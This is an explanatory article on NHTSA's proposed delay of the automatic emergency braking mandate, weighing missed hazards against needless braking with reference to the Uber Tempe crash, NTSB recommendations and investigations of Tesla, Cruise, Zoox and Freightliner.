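On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final, as does Land Line's statement that large carmakers "now have until" 2031.

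NHTSA's main evidence concerns missed hazards. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, braking systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also said it was uncertain whether carmakers could comply in time, and worried that they might be unable to sell some vehicles. It asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, but its press release included none.

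NHTSA's and the carmakers' concerns are connected, because a carmaker could pass more of the tests by making its system quicker to brake, but its cars would then make more needless stops. The two extra years are useful if the companies use them to improve sensors and software instead. But if the performance requirements are about right, the companies will also be selling cars for two more years that fail to brake for avoidable hazards.

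Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She argued that the original rule had already given the industry more than five years and that some form of AEB was in 90% of new cars. The 90% figure only partly supports her argument, because AEB that merely meets the 2016 commitment is much less capable than a system that must stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road.

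### How many needless stops would cancel the benefit

NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 24,000 is about one injury prevented for every 125 million miles. Needless stops could cause injuries that offset some of those prevented.

The available figures don't show how often a needless hard stop hurts somebody. At one injury per 1,000 needless stops, the standard would cause as many injuries as it prevented if it added one such stop every 125,000 miles, or about one per car every ten years. At one injury per 10,000 stops, the break-even point would be about one added stop per car per year. Both injury rates are invented to illustrate why false-alarm data matter so much to the dispute. The carmakers could strengthen their case considerably by publishing how often their systems brake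 needlessly now and how much more often they would if tuned to pass the new tests.

Boursorama reports that NHTSA estimates the rule will cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Those benefits would outweigh many minor annoyances from false braking, but far fewer rear-end crashes caused by it.

### Switching the system off

Drivers whose cars brake needlessly will want to turn AEB off, but FMVSS 127 mostly forbids carmakers to provide an off switch. AEB must return to its full default mode every time the car starts, with an exception for some off-road driving. If the system detects a fault or reduces its own performance below the required level, it must warn the driver with a light.

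There are exceptions for police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive. A broader exception allows a carmaker to let AEB switch off when the driver activates another system that would have "a negative ancillary impact on AEB operation". Uber gave almost exactly this reason for shutting off Volvo's City Safety.

Lawyers would have to decide whether the exception covers an automated driving system (ADS) that another company had added to the car. But the exception does not require the second system to brake as effectively as the one it replaces. The NTSB had criticised Uber for leaving that same gap in braking.

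NHTSA's work on cars without pedals has a similar weakness. In June 2026, the agency proposed changing its general brake standard, FMVSS 135, so that a car with no human controls could comply, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Testers would measure such a car's stopping distance from the moment the ADS sends an electronic command to the brakes.

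Measuring stopping distance from the braking command is a sensible way to test brakes, but it would not detect action suppression, because Uber's software held back the command itself. A car could recognise a pedestrian, wait a full second before sending the command, and still record an excellent stopping distance. To catch the delay, a rule would have to measure from the moment the hazard appeared.

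### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine such designs before companies tested them in traffic. It recommended that NHTSA require every developer testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment (H-19-47). NHTSA would then continually evaluate these assessments and decide whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators' attention (H-19-48).

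NHTSA (2020) declined the NTSB's recommendations in a letter of 6 March. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information from a safety perspective. He considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement. NHTSA still asked the NTSB to classify its answer as "Open-Acceptable", a label for a recommendation that an agency has not yet carried out but is handling satisfactorily.

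The NTSB had reason to resist that label. Sumwalt told the Senate in 2019 that when NHTSA had declined to verify that carmakers restricted partial automation to suitable roads, the board classified its response as "Open—Unacceptable". He also accepted the premise of NHTSA's later argument, that nobody had a good standard test of what an ADS can perceive, and compared the problem to devising a "vision test". But he drew the opposite conclusion, that regulators should examine a company's safeguards as a whole because they lacked a single measure.

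Sumwalt's argument fits the Tempe case better. An examiner could have asked what the car would do if it recognised a pedestrian late, even without a way to score its perception software. But a mandatory report would have helped only if it described Uber's emergency braking in detail. Under NHTSA's voluntary template, companies summarise 12 topics, including how the car detects and responds to objects, and a company could write a truthful summary without mentioning a one-second delay.

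NHTSA later proposed a national programme called AV STEP, which would have let companies volunteer for more federal scrutiny of their automated vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026, on the same day it proposed the new brake rules. Even if the programme had gone ahead, a company in Uber's position could have stayed out.

The board similarly recommended that states require developers to apply for permission to test. The application would include a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would review it before the state issued a permit. The board made this recommendation directly to Arizona and asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to adopt it. Sumwalt criticised Arizona for not developing such a process in the twenty months since the crash. A 2021 Arizona law largely kept the self-certification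 approach of the governor's earlier orders.

Federal regulators have instead concentrated on what happens after a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. This requirement would have alerted the agency to many of the rear-end collisions in Uber's fleet. It would have been much less useful for discovering action suppression, because there is no crash to report when a test car fails to brake for a pedestrian but the operator brakes in time, or when the car stops needlessly and the driver behind also manages to stop.

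J3018, from the engineering body SAE International, is the main technical guidance for operators who test prototype automated vehicles on public roads. It covers how companies should select, train and supervise these operators, who take over when the system fails. SAE has revised it since the Tempe crash, but compliance is voluntary unless a state or contract requires it.

### Complaints about needless braking

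Since the Tempe crash, NHTSA has also investigated vehicles for false braking, the error Uber was trying to avoid. In May 2023 it opened an inquiry into Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that AEB had activated with no obstacle in the road. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. The inquiry was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line.

A needless stop is especially dangerous in a loaded lorry, which other drivers do not expect to halt on an open road. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, told a House committee in 2024 that a technology proven on cars might not work on lorries. He pointed out that liquid moves in a tanker and that every load changes how a lorry stops. An automatic system therefore has more trouble judging how early to brake, as well as whether to brake.

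NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla involved many more vehicles, about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency opened it in February 2022, after 354 owners complained within nine months that their cars had braked unexpectedly while the driver-assistance system was on. At that point, the agency knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. If each car had driven 9,000 miles in those nine months, there would have been about one complaint for every 10 million miles. The true rate of needless braking was certainly higher, since most drivers never report it to a federal agency.

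In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, after three crashes in which other vehicles ran into the back of Cruise cars that had braked hard. Cruise recalled about 1,200 cars in August 2024 to update their software, and the agency closed the inquiry. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, after two motorcyclists suffered minor injuries when they ran into the back of Zoox test cars that had also braked hard. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for a software update in 2025.

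These crashes support the Uber engineers' claim that needless braking can injure people. Cruise and Zoox changed their software after their cars had braked too readily in traffic, whereas Uber restricted its car's braking in advance and relied on the operator. A driverless taxi has no operator to catch its mistakes, so by the earlier threshold calculation it should brake even when the chance of a real hazard is very small. Running it safely therefore means accepting some needless stops.

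### Whether the remedies made cars miss more

A software update can reduce needless braking by improving detection, or by making the car wait for stronger evidence before it brakes, as Uber's pause did. Passengers and following drivers would notice the same improvement either way, but a car that waits will miss more hazards.

In a recall for needless hard braking, the company has to show that its cars no longer do it. The recall process does little to show whether the cars still brake when they should. NHTSA might ask about that too, but a fall in complaints and rear-end crashes would not answer the question.

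Nobody can answer it quickly from crash records either, because serious missed hazards are rare. Drivers in the United States kill a pedestrian about once every 400 million miles. If Zoox's 258 recalled vehicles each drove 20,000 miles a year, they would take nearly 80 years to cover that distance. Even if the update doubled the car's risk of killing a pedestrian, the fleet's crash record would probably look no different for decades. There is even less evidence from Cruise, because it had already suspended its driverless service in October 2023 and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

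A developer can get much better evidence by running the old and new software on the same recordings. If the new version drops 95% of the false emergencies and still recognises every real one as early as before, the update has improved detection. If it drops as many false emergencies but recognises some real ones half a second later, part of the smoother ride comes from delays that leave the car less distance to stop. Staged tests can add hazards that seldom appear in recordings, such as a child stepping out between parked cars. The company would have to publish its results for both false and real emergencies, because either can improve on its own while the car becomes more dangerous.
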